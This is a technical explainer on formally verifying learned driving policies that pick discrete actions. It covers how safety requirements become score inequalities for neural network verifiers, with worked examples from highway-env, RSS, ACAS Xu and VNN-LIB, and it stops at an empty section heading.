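# Checking the discrete actions of learned driving policies against safety requirements

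## How a learned policy picks a driving action and what a safety requirement asks of it

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Engineers can write this mapping by hand as a set of rules, or they can train a function, usually a neural network, which makes it a learned policy. Many learned policies choose from a short list of actions, such as brake, keep speed or change lane left. At each step, the network gives each action a number, called its action score, and the car carries out the action with the highest score. Researchers call the car that the policy drives the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic.

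Safety rules are easy to state when the policy chooses from a small set of actions. For example, the rule "never move left when a car is alongside" specifies one action and one situation, and a program can search for a situation in which the network breaks it. It is less clear how safe the car is when the network passes this check, because the network only outputs a list of numbers, and whether the car collides with something also depends on the control software and other drivers.

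### One decision, from observation to steering

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy developed at Ford for a three-lane highway. The network computes its scores from 27 numbers alone. Of these, 24 describe up to six nearby vehicles (the closest one ahead and the closest one behind in each lane), giving each vehicle's distance and relative speed both along and across the road. The other three are the ego vehicle's forward speed, sideways position and sideways speed. The paper calls the 27 numbers a minimum for highway driving and notes that they do not suffice for on-ramps, exits or restricted lanes.

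From these inputs the network computes 12 action scores, because the designers combined four choices of speed (maintain, accelerate, brake, hard brake) with three choices of lane (keep, left, right). A rule called argmax then selects the action with the highest score. If $Q(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, the policy is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a).$$

Argmax uses only the order of the scores, so the car carries out the highest-scoring action in the same way whether its score is 0.001 or 10 above the next highest.

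The selected action is a label that a low-level controller must turn into steering, throttle and braking. For a lane change in the Ford design, the software sets the desired sideways offset to one lane width. A conventional feedback controller then computes the steering command from that offset, the car's heading error, its speed, the curvature of the road and the time allowed for the manoeuvre. For speed, the designers can assign a fixed acceleration to each action or use a standard cruise-control law to set the target. They separate decisions from actuation because learning both might require a very large amount of training data.

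The car and the traffic then move, and the network does not select another action until the next decision step. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) and one decision per second, the car travels 25 metres between decisions.

### The highway-env simulator

Much of the research on checking such policies uses highway-env, an open-source simulator that the Farama Foundation maintains. Farama Foundation's *Highway* describes the default set-up as a 40-second drive on a straight four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. The simulator updates the cars' motion 15 times per second, but the policy chooses an action once per second, so each action lasts for 15 updates.

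The policy receives a small table with one row per vehicle. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that includes a version of the simulator, each row holds five values: whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each of those directions. Positions are relative to the ego vehicle, and the simulator scales them to roughly the range from −1 to 1.

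There are five actions, and Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains what each one changes:

- LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT move the target lane by one.
- FASTER and SLOWER move the target speed up or down.
- IDLE leaves both targets alone.

Low-level controllers then steer and accelerate the car towards its targets, so the car's motion can differ from what an action's name suggests. Some actions are unavailable at times, such as a lane change at the edge of the road or FASTER at maximum speed. If the policy selects an unavailable action, the simulator treats it as IDLE.

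The policy receives rewards during training. The Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* lists a reward of −1 for a collision and up to 0.4 for high speed. The speed reward rises linearly from zero at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s. The simulator's source code, also from the Farama Foundation, adds up to 0.1 for driving in the right-most lanes.

### What the scores measure

In value-based learning an action score is an estimate of future reward. The training program lets the policy try actions in the simulator, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the network until its scores predict them. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1, the total that the policy tries to maximise from time $t$ is

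$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The ideal score of an action is the expected value of this total if the car takes the action now and the best available actions afterwards. Nageshrao and colleagues write it as a recursion, the Bellman equation, where $s'$ is the situation that follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right].$$

Danger lowers this number only through the collision penalty and the rewards lost after a crash, so the reward for speed can outweigh it. In a hypothetical case with highway-env's weights, a car can hold 25 m/s at no risk and earn 0.2 per step, or drive at 30 m/s and earn 0.4 per step, with a 30% chance of an immediate crash that ends the drive. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long drive ahead, the safe choice has an expected reward of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, and the risky one has an expected reward of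 0.7 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5. Argmax selects the risky action even though the network has estimated both values correctly. Many designers weight crashes more heavily, which lowers the crash risk at which the safe action scores higher, but the score is still a sum of rewards, and nobody can read a crash probability off it.

Other policies output probabilities. Here the network gives each action a number $z_a$, an unnormalised log-probability, and the software converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

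$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}.$$

The conversion preserves order, so argmax picks the same action from the $z$ values as from the probabilities. Each probability is how often the policy would select that action if it sampled instead of taking the argmax. A probability of 0.9 for FASTER reflects how strongly training favoured FASTER in similar situations, not a 90% chance that FASTER will end well.

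The network's scores are also approximations. Nageshrao and colleagues warn that even after training has converged, the network has a small chance of selecting an unsafe action. In their example, a car in the right-most open lane selects a lane change to the right, into a lane barricaded with concrete blocks.

### The ABZ 2025 case study

ABZ is a conference on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. For the 2025 edition, the organisers set researchers a shared problem, a safety controller for a car in highway-env, and supplied trained policies that were known to be unsafe. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes the specification in detail. The specification's central safety requirement, labelled SAF, is that no collision occurs.

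In the specification, driving is divided into cycles of $t$ seconds, called the response time. In each cycle, the ego vehicle observes its surroundings and selects an action, which stays in force until the next cycle. Other vehicles can change their actions at any time, so a car ahead can brake in the first half of a cycle and accelerate in the second without the policy being able to react in between. The specification also assumes that the highway has at least one vehicle and a fixed number of lanes, and that all vehicles drive in the same direction. Bombarda and colleagues found that the simulator's observations cover the ego vehicle and the four closest vehicles ahead of it, within 200 metres.

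In the single-lane version, the car can only change speed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes a network for this version with three outputs, for brake, idle and accelerate. The action with the highest output is selected (argmax), and ties go to the lowest speed. The surrounding software then computes the acceleration from the selected action. Slides by Prebet and colleagues quote the specification's definition of FASTER, under which the car accelerates at up to a fixed maximum rate until it reaches top speed and then holds that speed. The multi-lane version adds two lane changes, which raise the question of whether there is room in the next lane.

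### Forbidden actions, required actions and outcomes

A safety requirement can forbid a policy from taking an action in a given situation, require it to take one, or rule out an outcome. These three kinds of requirement differ in how much choice they leave the policy and in what is needed to check them.

The organisers' repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, contains an example of a forbidden action. The ego vehicle must stay in its lane because moving one lane to the right would violate the safety distance to a vehicle further right. This rules out LANE_RIGHT but permits the other four actions, so a policy that selects FASTER and hits the car ahead still satisfies the requirement.

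Requiring an action is much stricter. In another of the repository's scenarios, the ego vehicle approaches a slower vehicle in its lane and keeps braking to maintain the safety distance. The corresponding rule, "select SLOWER whenever the gap is below the safety distance", forbids the other four actions. This can be too strict. The repository's next scenario begins with the same approach, but the ego vehicle moves into the right lane and accelerates, which the rule would not allow.

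These requirements can also contradict each other. Bombarda and colleagues wrote one rule requiring the car to brake when the gap is too short and another requiring it to move right when the right lane is free. Both can apply in the same second, but the car can carry out only one action. They resolved the conflict by applying the braking rule only when the right lane is not free. However, their definition of a free lane counts only vehicles ahead, so the software can follow the rule and still steer into the path of a car coming up from behind in the right lane.

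A requirement on an outcome names no action at all. SAF is one. Another limits the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two cars would touch if both kept their present speeds. For a car following another in the same lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_r - v_f},$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. If the rear car is not the faster one, the gap never closes and the time to collision is infinite. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, a project page for work that Duong Dinh Tran and four colleagues presented at ABZ 2025, requires that the time to collision with any other vehicle never fall below 2 seconds. The threshold follows a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings, which place the boundary for emergency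 action at 2 seconds.

When a requirement forbids or demands an action, running the network once shows whether the policy complies in a given situation, and an inequality between action scores can express the rule. One run shows little about whether the policy meets a requirement on an outcome, such as avoiding a collision, because the outcome also depends on what the low-level controller does with the action, on later decisions, and on other drivers. Converting such a requirement into a rule about actions involves working out which actions lead to the outcome in which situations, and this requires assumptions about how other drivers will behave.

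### The RSS safe distance

The most widely used calculation of this kind comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. No policy can rule out every accident, since a car hemmed in by traffic on a highway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident, provided that other drivers stay within stated limits. For one car following another, this means keeping a minimum gap.

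The gap has to cover a particular worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it reacts, and during that time it may even be accelerating. After that it brakes, at no less than some guaranteed rate, until it stops. The smallest gap at which the two cars do not touch is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

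Here $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is the braking the rear car is sure to achieve, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

In one example, a rear car travels at 25 m/s and a front car at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, and the acceleration and braking rates are 5 m/s² for both cars.

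| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\,\rho$ | Distance the rear car travels at its present speed before it reacts | 25 × 1 = 25 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2$ | Extra distance if it accelerates during that time | ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 m |
| $(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2 / 2b_{\min}$ | Its braking distance from the higher speed, now 30 m/s | 900 / 10 = 90 m |
| $v_f^2 / 2b_{\max}$ | Braking distance of the front car, which the formula subtracts | 400 / 10 = 40 m |

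The safe distance is 25 + 2.5 + 90 − 40 = 77.5 metres. Once the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is long enough again.

The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. If the policy chose an action twice a second, cutting the response time to 0.5 seconds, the safe distance in the example would drop to 48.75 metres. The hardest parameter to set is $b_{\max}$, because the braking ability of the car in front is unknown. If that car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the guarantee no longer holds. A very large $b_{\max}$ avoids this problem but treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which raises the distance in the example to 117.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one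 another.

RSS and time to collision can lead to very different conclusions about the same scene. At the speeds in the example, the cars close at 5 m/s, so the 2-second rule is satisfied down to a gap of 10 metres. If the front car braked at 5 m/s² at that gap, it would stop after 40 metres, leaving the rear car 50 metres of road. The rear car would need 87.5 metres to stop, even if it did not accelerate first. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, the time to collision is infinite at any gap, while RSS still gives a minimum of 55 metres. Time to collision assumes constant speeds, so it does not account for the sudden braking that RSS covers.

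The ABZ specification suggests the RSS formula as its measure of safe distance. RSS measures from the front bumper of the rear car to the rear bumper of the front car, whereas highway-env reports the centres of the vehicles, so Bombarda and colleagues subtract one car length from the observed distance. They also convert the scaled observations back into metres and metres per second. Even then, the safe distance can be longer than the range at which the policy observes the car ahead, in which case the gap may already be too short when that car first appears.

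## Writing a requirement as a comparison of scores

To check that a network obeys the rule "never move left when a car is alongside", an engineer has to state the rule in numbers. The situation becomes a region of inputs, and the ban becomes a score comparison, an inequality between action scores that must hold everywhere in that region. A program called a verifier then either proves the inequality or returns a counterexample, an input in the region that violates it.

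### From a situation to a region

Take a hypothetical policy that receives two numbers about the nearest car: $x_0$, its distance ahead of the ego vehicle in metres (negative if it is behind), and $x_1$, its distance to the left in lane widths. An engineer might write "a car is alongside on the left" as

$$X = \{x : -8 \le x_0 \le 8,\;\; 0.5 \le x_1 \le 1.5\}.$$

The region is a box because each input has its own lower and upper limit. Choosing the limits takes judgement, because the requirement does not cover situations outside them. For example, this box excludes a car that is 9 metres back and closing fast.

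Real input tables make the region more complicated. In highway-env, the car alongside can appear in any row of the table, so the region is a union of boxes, one for each row, with the other rows unconstrained. In the ABZ case study, the table lists only the closest vehicles ahead, so it omits a car alongside but slightly behind, and no region of inputs can represent that car.

Leaving rows free also allows impossible traffic, such as two cars in the same place. A proof is still valid, since it only covers more inputs than it needs to. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about learned controllers for computer networks, and adds that an engineer who gets an unrealistic counterexample can narrow the region and run the check again.

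### "Never" and "always"

Let $s_a(x)$ be the score of action $a$ at input $x$, and let the highest score win. The policy never selects $a$ in the region if, at every input, some other action outscores it:

$$\forall x \in X \;\; \exists b \neq a : \; s_b(x) > s_a(x).$$

The action $b$ can differ from one input to the next. In one part of the region idle may beat left, and in another part braking may. The policy always selects $a$ if $a$ outscores every other action at every input:

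$$\forall x \in X \;\; \forall b \neq a : \; s_a(x) > s_b(x).$$

Verifiers look for a failure, so the engineer gives them the negation. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, describe such a query as a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, where the output condition usually negates the requirement. The answer "unsat" means that no input meets both conditions, so the requirement holds. The answer "sat" comes with a counterexample. The two negations are

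$$\text{never } a: \;\; \exists x \in X \;\; \forall b \neq a : \; s_a(x) \ge s_b(x)$$

$$\text{always } a: \;\; \exists x \in X \;\; \exists b \neq a : \; s_b(x) \ge s_a(x)$$

With five actions, checking "never left" takes one query with four inequalities, which must all hold at the same input to violate the requirement. "Always brake" is violated if any one of four inequalities holds. The engineer can check each inequality in a separate query, and the requirement holds only if all four queries return unsat.

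One phrase in a rule can also cover several actions. Ford's highway policy has 12 actions, and four of them move left, one for each choice of speed. "Never move left" therefore bans four actions, and each ban needs its own query with 11 inequalities.

### Ties

The negations above use ≥, so a tie counts as a failure. For example, if left and idle tie for the top score, the query for "never left" counts left as selected. This is the cautious choice when nobody knows how the software breaks ties, and Zangooei and colleagues write their queries the same way.

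If the tie rule is known, the query can match it. In the single-lane ABZ network, ties go to the lowest speed, so the car accelerates only when accelerate scores strictly higher than both brake and idle. An exact query for "never accelerate" would therefore use > instead of ≥. With ≥, the verifier could return a counterexample in which the scores tie and the car brakes.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause trouble because computers round numbers. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and a lead of 0.00001 can vanish or change sign between the two. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, used to accept counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains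 that under that rule, one verifier could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the scores with a fixed version of the software. If those scores miss the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but its answer does not count against another verifier that proved the requirement. An engineer can avoid the problem by asking for a small margin, $s_b(x) \ge s_a(x) + 0.001$, so that $s_b(x)$ is still higher after rounding errors of 0.0001 in each score.

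### The ACAS Xu properties

Much of this practice comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. An early design stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers replaced with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then tested ten properties of these networks with a new verifier.

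In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so every inequality in the previous sections turns round. Three of the properties constrain the score of clear of conflict (COC) in different ways:

| Property | Situation | What must hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$ | The other aircraft is distant and much slower | COC scores at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| $\phi_2$ | The same | COC does not have the highest score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
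| $\phi_3$ | The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | COC does not have the lowest score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |

Only $\phi_3$ determines whether the system selects COC. The cap in $\phi_1$ holds if COC scores 1400 and weak left scores 1200, even though the aircraft then turns left. $\phi_2$ requires only that COC is not the worst of the five advisories, so COC could still be the fourth best.

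A failure of $\phi_2$ is more informative than a pass. At each of the 35 counterexamples, COC had the worst score, so the network advised a turn even though the other aircraft was at least 55,900 feet (17 km) away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later found to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

$\phi_3$ is a "never" requirement. It guarantees some turn but does not specify the direction. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that meeting such properties does not prove that the aircraft avoid each other.

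The list also contains the other forms. $\phi_5$ is an "always" requirement that strong right have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. $\phi_7$ bans both strong turns when the vertical separation is large. $\phi_8$ allows either COC or weak left, so it is violated only where another advisory has the lowest score, and the verifier found such an input.

Engineers who borrow these properties for a driving policy that picks the action with the highest score have to reverse the comparison. Otherwise, proving that "left does not have the lowest score" shows only that left is not the policy's last choice.

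### Caps and single rivals in a driving example

Suppose a driving policy has three actions (left, idle and right) and a car is alongside on the left. An engineer might try to write "never left" in three ways: as a cap ("left scores at most 5"), as a comparison with one other action ("left scores below right"), or in the exact form ("left scores below idle or below right"). The table applies all three to four made-up sets of scores.

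| Left | Idle | Right | Selected | Left at most 5 | Left below right | Left below idle or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Left | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | Idle | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | Idle | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Right | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The cap holds in the first row, where the car moves left into its neighbour, and fails in the third, where the car stays in its lane. It gives the wrong result in both cases because the cap limits only one score, while the choice of action depends on how that score compares with the others.

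If right outscores left throughout the region, the policy can never select left there, but this condition is stricter than necessary. In the second row, idle outscores left, so the policy does not select left, whatever right's score is. With only two actions, requiring right to outscore left is equivalent to requiring that the policy never select left.

An engineer may still prefer to compare left with a single rival, right. The verifier then has only one quantity to bound, $s_{\text{right}}(x) - s_{\text{left}}(x)$, and a proof that it is always positive shows that the policy never chooses left. If the check fails, the engineer can run the network on the counterexample to see which action scores highest. If another action beats left there, the counterexample doesn't show a violation, and the engineer runs the exact query next.

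### The safe-decision form

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the single-rival form in 2021. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the standard way of writing a property put one output in a fixed interval, which suits a speed limit on a motor but not a choice between actions. They proposed what they call a safe-decision property:

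$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0] \wedge \dots \wedge x_n \in [a_n, b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_j > y_i,$$

where the $x$ values are inputs and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the scores of two actions. In their first example, a drone can turn right or left and has sensors that measure the distance to obstacles, scaled so that 1 means a metre or more. If the distance on the right is at most 0.07 and all the other distances are larger, right must score below left. The drone has only these two actions, so the inequality both bans right and requires left.

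With more than two actions, showing that $i$ scores lower than $j$ is enough to prove that the policy never selects $i$. Proving that the policy always selects $j$ takes one such inequality for each of the other actions. Corsi and colleagues use the exact condition for never selecting an action in their requirement for a robot arm whose network has 12 outputs. When a joint is at its left limit, the score for rotating it further left must be lower than at least one of the other scores.

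Their paper also uses SAT for a property that holds and UNSAT for one that fails, the opposite of Katz and Kazak's convention. Anyone comparing published results needs to know which convention each paper follows.

### Policies that sample

All these encodings assume that the policy takes the top-scoring action. Zangooei and colleagues note that many policies sample actions from the network's probabilities during training, to explore, and that designers commonly switch to the top action for deployment. If a deployed policy keeps sampling, it can still choose left even when a proof shows that left never has the top score.

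For example, let the unnormalised log-probabilities be 1 for left, 2 for idle and 0 for right. Idle outscores left, so the requirement holds. The probability of left is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.24,$$

so the car would move left in about one decision in four. The formula never gives exactly zero, whatever the scores.

For a sampling policy, the requirement has to limit a probability. If some rival leads action $a$ by $m$, then

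$$p_a \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

A lead of 6.91 is enough to keep $p_a$ below 1 in 1,000 in a single decision. Over 40 decisions in the same situation, a policy with $p_a$ at that limit would have about a 4% chance of selecting the forbidden action at least once.

### Masks

In some systems, a mask removes certain actions after the network has scored them, and argmax then picks the highest-scoring action that remains. If the mask always removes left when a car is alongside, the policy cannot select left in that situation. The proof then has to show that the mask works, but it doesn't have to show anything about the network.

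When the mask leaves left available, the policy avoids left only if another available action scores higher. Suppose left scores 4, idle 3 and right 5. The unmasked network satisfies the requirement "never select left" because right scores higher than left. But if the car is already in the right-most lane and the mask removes right, the policy selects left. A valid requirement therefore compares left only with the available actions. If the mask depends on the inputs, the engineer splits the input region and writes a separate query for each set of available actions.

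Highway-env treats an unavailable action as IDLE. In the same example, the network selects LANE_RIGHT and the car stays in its lane, so the proof about left still holds. But a proof that IDLE never has the top score when the gap ahead is too short does not guarantee that the car avoids IDLE, because at maximum speed the network can select FASTER, which the simulator turns into IDLE.

Filters can also make a counterexample harmless. Kazak and colleagues caution that some of the systems in which they found faults contain checks that override the network. The same applies to driving policies such as the one in *DRNet* (Xu, Chen and Wang, 2024), which scores five actions and adds a safety check meant to let only safe ones through, so a result about its network alone does not describe what the car does.

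For policies that output probabilities, the filter can be a final layer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that sets the probability of every output that breaks a logical rule to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. A policy that samples from the rescaled probabilities cannot pick an excluded action, a guarantee that a score comparison alone cannot provide.

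### What a wide margin means

A larger gap between two scores does not by itself make a decision safer. If idle scores 3 points higher than left at one input and 0.01 points higher at another, the car takes the same action at both. The size of the gap also depends on the network's scale. If an engineer multiplied all the scores by ten, every gap would grow tenfold and the car would drive exactly as before.

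Within one network, the margin between two unnormalised log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures how strongly training favoured one action over the other. The margin between two estimates of future reward is the difference in predicted reward. Neither margin measures danger. In the earlier calculation with highway-env's rewards, a perfectly trained network would score the option with a 30% crash risk 0.5 higher than the alternative. Raising the reward for speed would widen that margin without changing the crash risk.

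Margins are more useful as protection against small errors. If the difference between two scores changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the inputs, a margin of $m$ cannot disappear unless the inputs change by at least $m/L$. A network with a wide margin may therefore tolerate less sensor noise than one with a narrow margin if its scores change more steeply.

A verifier can also measure this tolerance directly. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if it chooses the same action for every input whose values all lie within δ of it. They tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. For one of them, the verifier found that changing the values by up to 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changing them by up to 0.025 could not. The advisory is therefore stable near that input, but it could still be wrong throughout that neighbourhood.

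### VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read their queries in a shared language called VNN-LIB, which refers to a network stored in a separate file in a format called ONNX. For the hypothetical policy with two inputs, and with its outputs in the order left, idle, right, "never left" looks like this in version 2.0, after a line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
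  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -8.0) (<= X[0] 8.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.5) (<= X[1] 1.5)))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[2]))
```

The first two assertions describe the box, and the last two state that left scores at least as high as idle and right. The file describes a counterexample, so the requirement holds if the verifier proves that no input satisfies all the assertions. An engineer who instead wrote the requirement in the file, with left scoring below the others, would get the opposite of the intended answer.

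*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old version had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language. The old version also had no way to state whether a query was about real or floating-point numbers, which matters when scores are nearly tied. In the example above, `float32` specifies floating-point numbers.

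A version 1.0 query could also describe only one run of a single network, but some requirements compare two runs. For example, an engineer might require that the policy never switch from SLOWER to FASTER when the gap ahead shrinks and nothing else changes. Zangooei and colleagues check requirements of this type by placing two copies of the policy side by side and listing every forbidden pair of actions. For this pair, the query tests whether SLOWER can score highest in the first copy while FASTER scores highest in the second, which takes eight inequalities with five actions. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the two copies into one model file first, whereas a version 2.0 query can declare both.

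Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in a 2.0 version, although verifiers fell back on 1.0 for anything they could not handle. The organisers aim to drop 1.0 in 2027. Support still varies between tools, and the VNN-LIB project keeps a database of each verifier's self-reported capabilities.

*Verifying a specification*, in the documentation for the higher-level language Vehicle, describes verifier queries as very hard to read or write and notes that many verifiers do not accept "or". Instead of writing these by hand, engineers can state the property once in a tool like Vehicle, which generates the queries from it.

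### Turning written rules into logic

Bortolotti and colleagues tested how well large language models translate written constraints into logical formulas. The models often produced formulas close to those of human experts, and did better when the description was more detailed. The study distinguishes formulas that are too strict, which rule out acceptable outputs, from those that are too permissive, which allow bad ones. In a driving requirement, a formula that is too strict would produce false alarms, and one that is too permissive would let a verifier prove a weaker rule than the written one.

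The example that the paper uses to illustrate its method shows how easily the meaning can shift. In words, the rule is that a car "can move forward" if it has a green light and nothing blocks the road. The paper writes this as

$$(\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow \text{forward}.$$

The sentence says the car may go forward when the light is green and the road is clear, but the formula says it must. The formula also allows the car to go on red. A safety rule would reverse the arrow, giving $\text{forward} \Rightarrow (\text{green} \wedge \text{clear})$. Of the eight combinations of the three variables, the first formula excludes one and the second excludes three. As score comparisons, the first is an "always forward" requirement on the region where the light is green and the road is clear, and the second is a "never forward" requirement everywhere else.

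The language models in this study also received a complete list of variables and their meanings, so they did not have to work out which measurements count as "clear". For a driving network, working this out means setting the limits of the box.

Camera inputs make requirements harder to write, because nobody can express "a car is alongside" as limits on individual pixels. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a second network to compress each image from a driving simulator into a short list of numbers. They group the compressed images by the control action recorded with each one and write requirements over these groups in a form of temporal logic, for example that the steering value must be negative for all left-turn images. Because their controller outputs a steering value, a requirement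 can limit that value to an interval instead of comparing scores. The same groups could be used for a policy with discrete actions, but they reflect what the recorded driver did, which may differ from what a written rule would require.

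## Proving that a forbidden action is never selected in a single decision

To prove that a policy never selects "left" in some region of inputs, a verifier has to cover every input in the region at once. Running the network on a million of those inputs proves nothing about the rest. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which is a search for an input that breaks the requirement. Falsification is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

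The network's structure makes this possible. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer. Most networks that verifiers handle then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(z, 0)$, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the action scores are plain weighted sums.

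### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces each neuron's value with a range. The verifier starts from the input box's limits, computes the lowest and highest value of each weighted sum, applies ReLU to both ends, and passes the resulting ranges to the next layer.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a small network that has two inputs, each between 1 and 2.

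1. One neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The next layer has a neuron that multiplies this output by −2 and another that multiplies it by 1. After ReLU, the former is always 0 and the latter lies between 0 and 1.
3. The final output adds the former to twice the latter, so it lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that the output never falls to −1 anywhere in the box, at roughly the cost of running the network twice.

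The true output always lies within the computed range, but the range can be much too wide. Suppose a policy has one input $d$ between 0 and 1, left scores $2d$, and idle scores $2d + 0.5$. Idle always scores 0.5 higher, so the policy never selects left. Interval bounds cannot prove this because the ranges overlap, with [0, 2] for left and [0.5, 2.5] for idle. These ranges allow left to score 2 while idle scores 0.5, which would require $d$ to be 1 and 0 at the same time, because interval bounds do not track that both scores depend on the same $d$.

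### Splitting the region

A narrower box gives narrower ranges, so the verifier can cut the region into pieces and check each one. With eight equal pieces, the example works out as follows:

| Piece | Highest score for left | Lowest score for idle | Idle leads by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.875 to 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

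Idle has the highest score in every piece, so it does throughout the region. Splitting the region into only four pieces would not quite be enough to prove this, because left's highest score would equal idle's lowest in each piece.

Splitting also suits requirements with several rivals, because the verifier can use idle as the rival in one piece and brake in another.

Splitting is hard when a policy has many inputs. Halving each of the 27 inputs of Ford's highway policy once would produce $2^{27}$ boxes, about 134 million. Verifiers reduce the work by splitting only the boxes they have not yet settled, as does ProVe, a tool that measures how much of a region violates a requirement. Even so, boxes where two scores are nearly equal may need many splits.

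### Bounding the difference

In the example, a better choice of quantity makes splitting unnecessary. The requirement depends only on idle's lead over left, which is

$$(2d + 0.5) - 2d = 0.5.$$

The two $2d$ terms cancel, and the lead is positive for every $d$.

The same trick works in a real network because all the scores are weighted sums of the same neurons in the layer before. If $h$ is the list of those neurons' outputs, then

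$$s_{\text{idle}} - s_{\text{left}} = (w_{\text{idle}} - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot h + (c_{\text{idle}} - c_{\text{left}}),$$

where the $w$ values are weights and the $c$ values are constants. The verifier subtracts the weights first and inserts the ranges afterwards, at almost no extra cost.

This only removes overlap that arises in the last layer. Suppose two neurons both compute $d$, and one feeds left while the other feeds idle. The lead is still 0.5, but interval bounds treat the two neurons as unrelated and give a range from −1.5 to 2.5. To cancel the terms, the verifier has to track how each neuron depends on the inputs.

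### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

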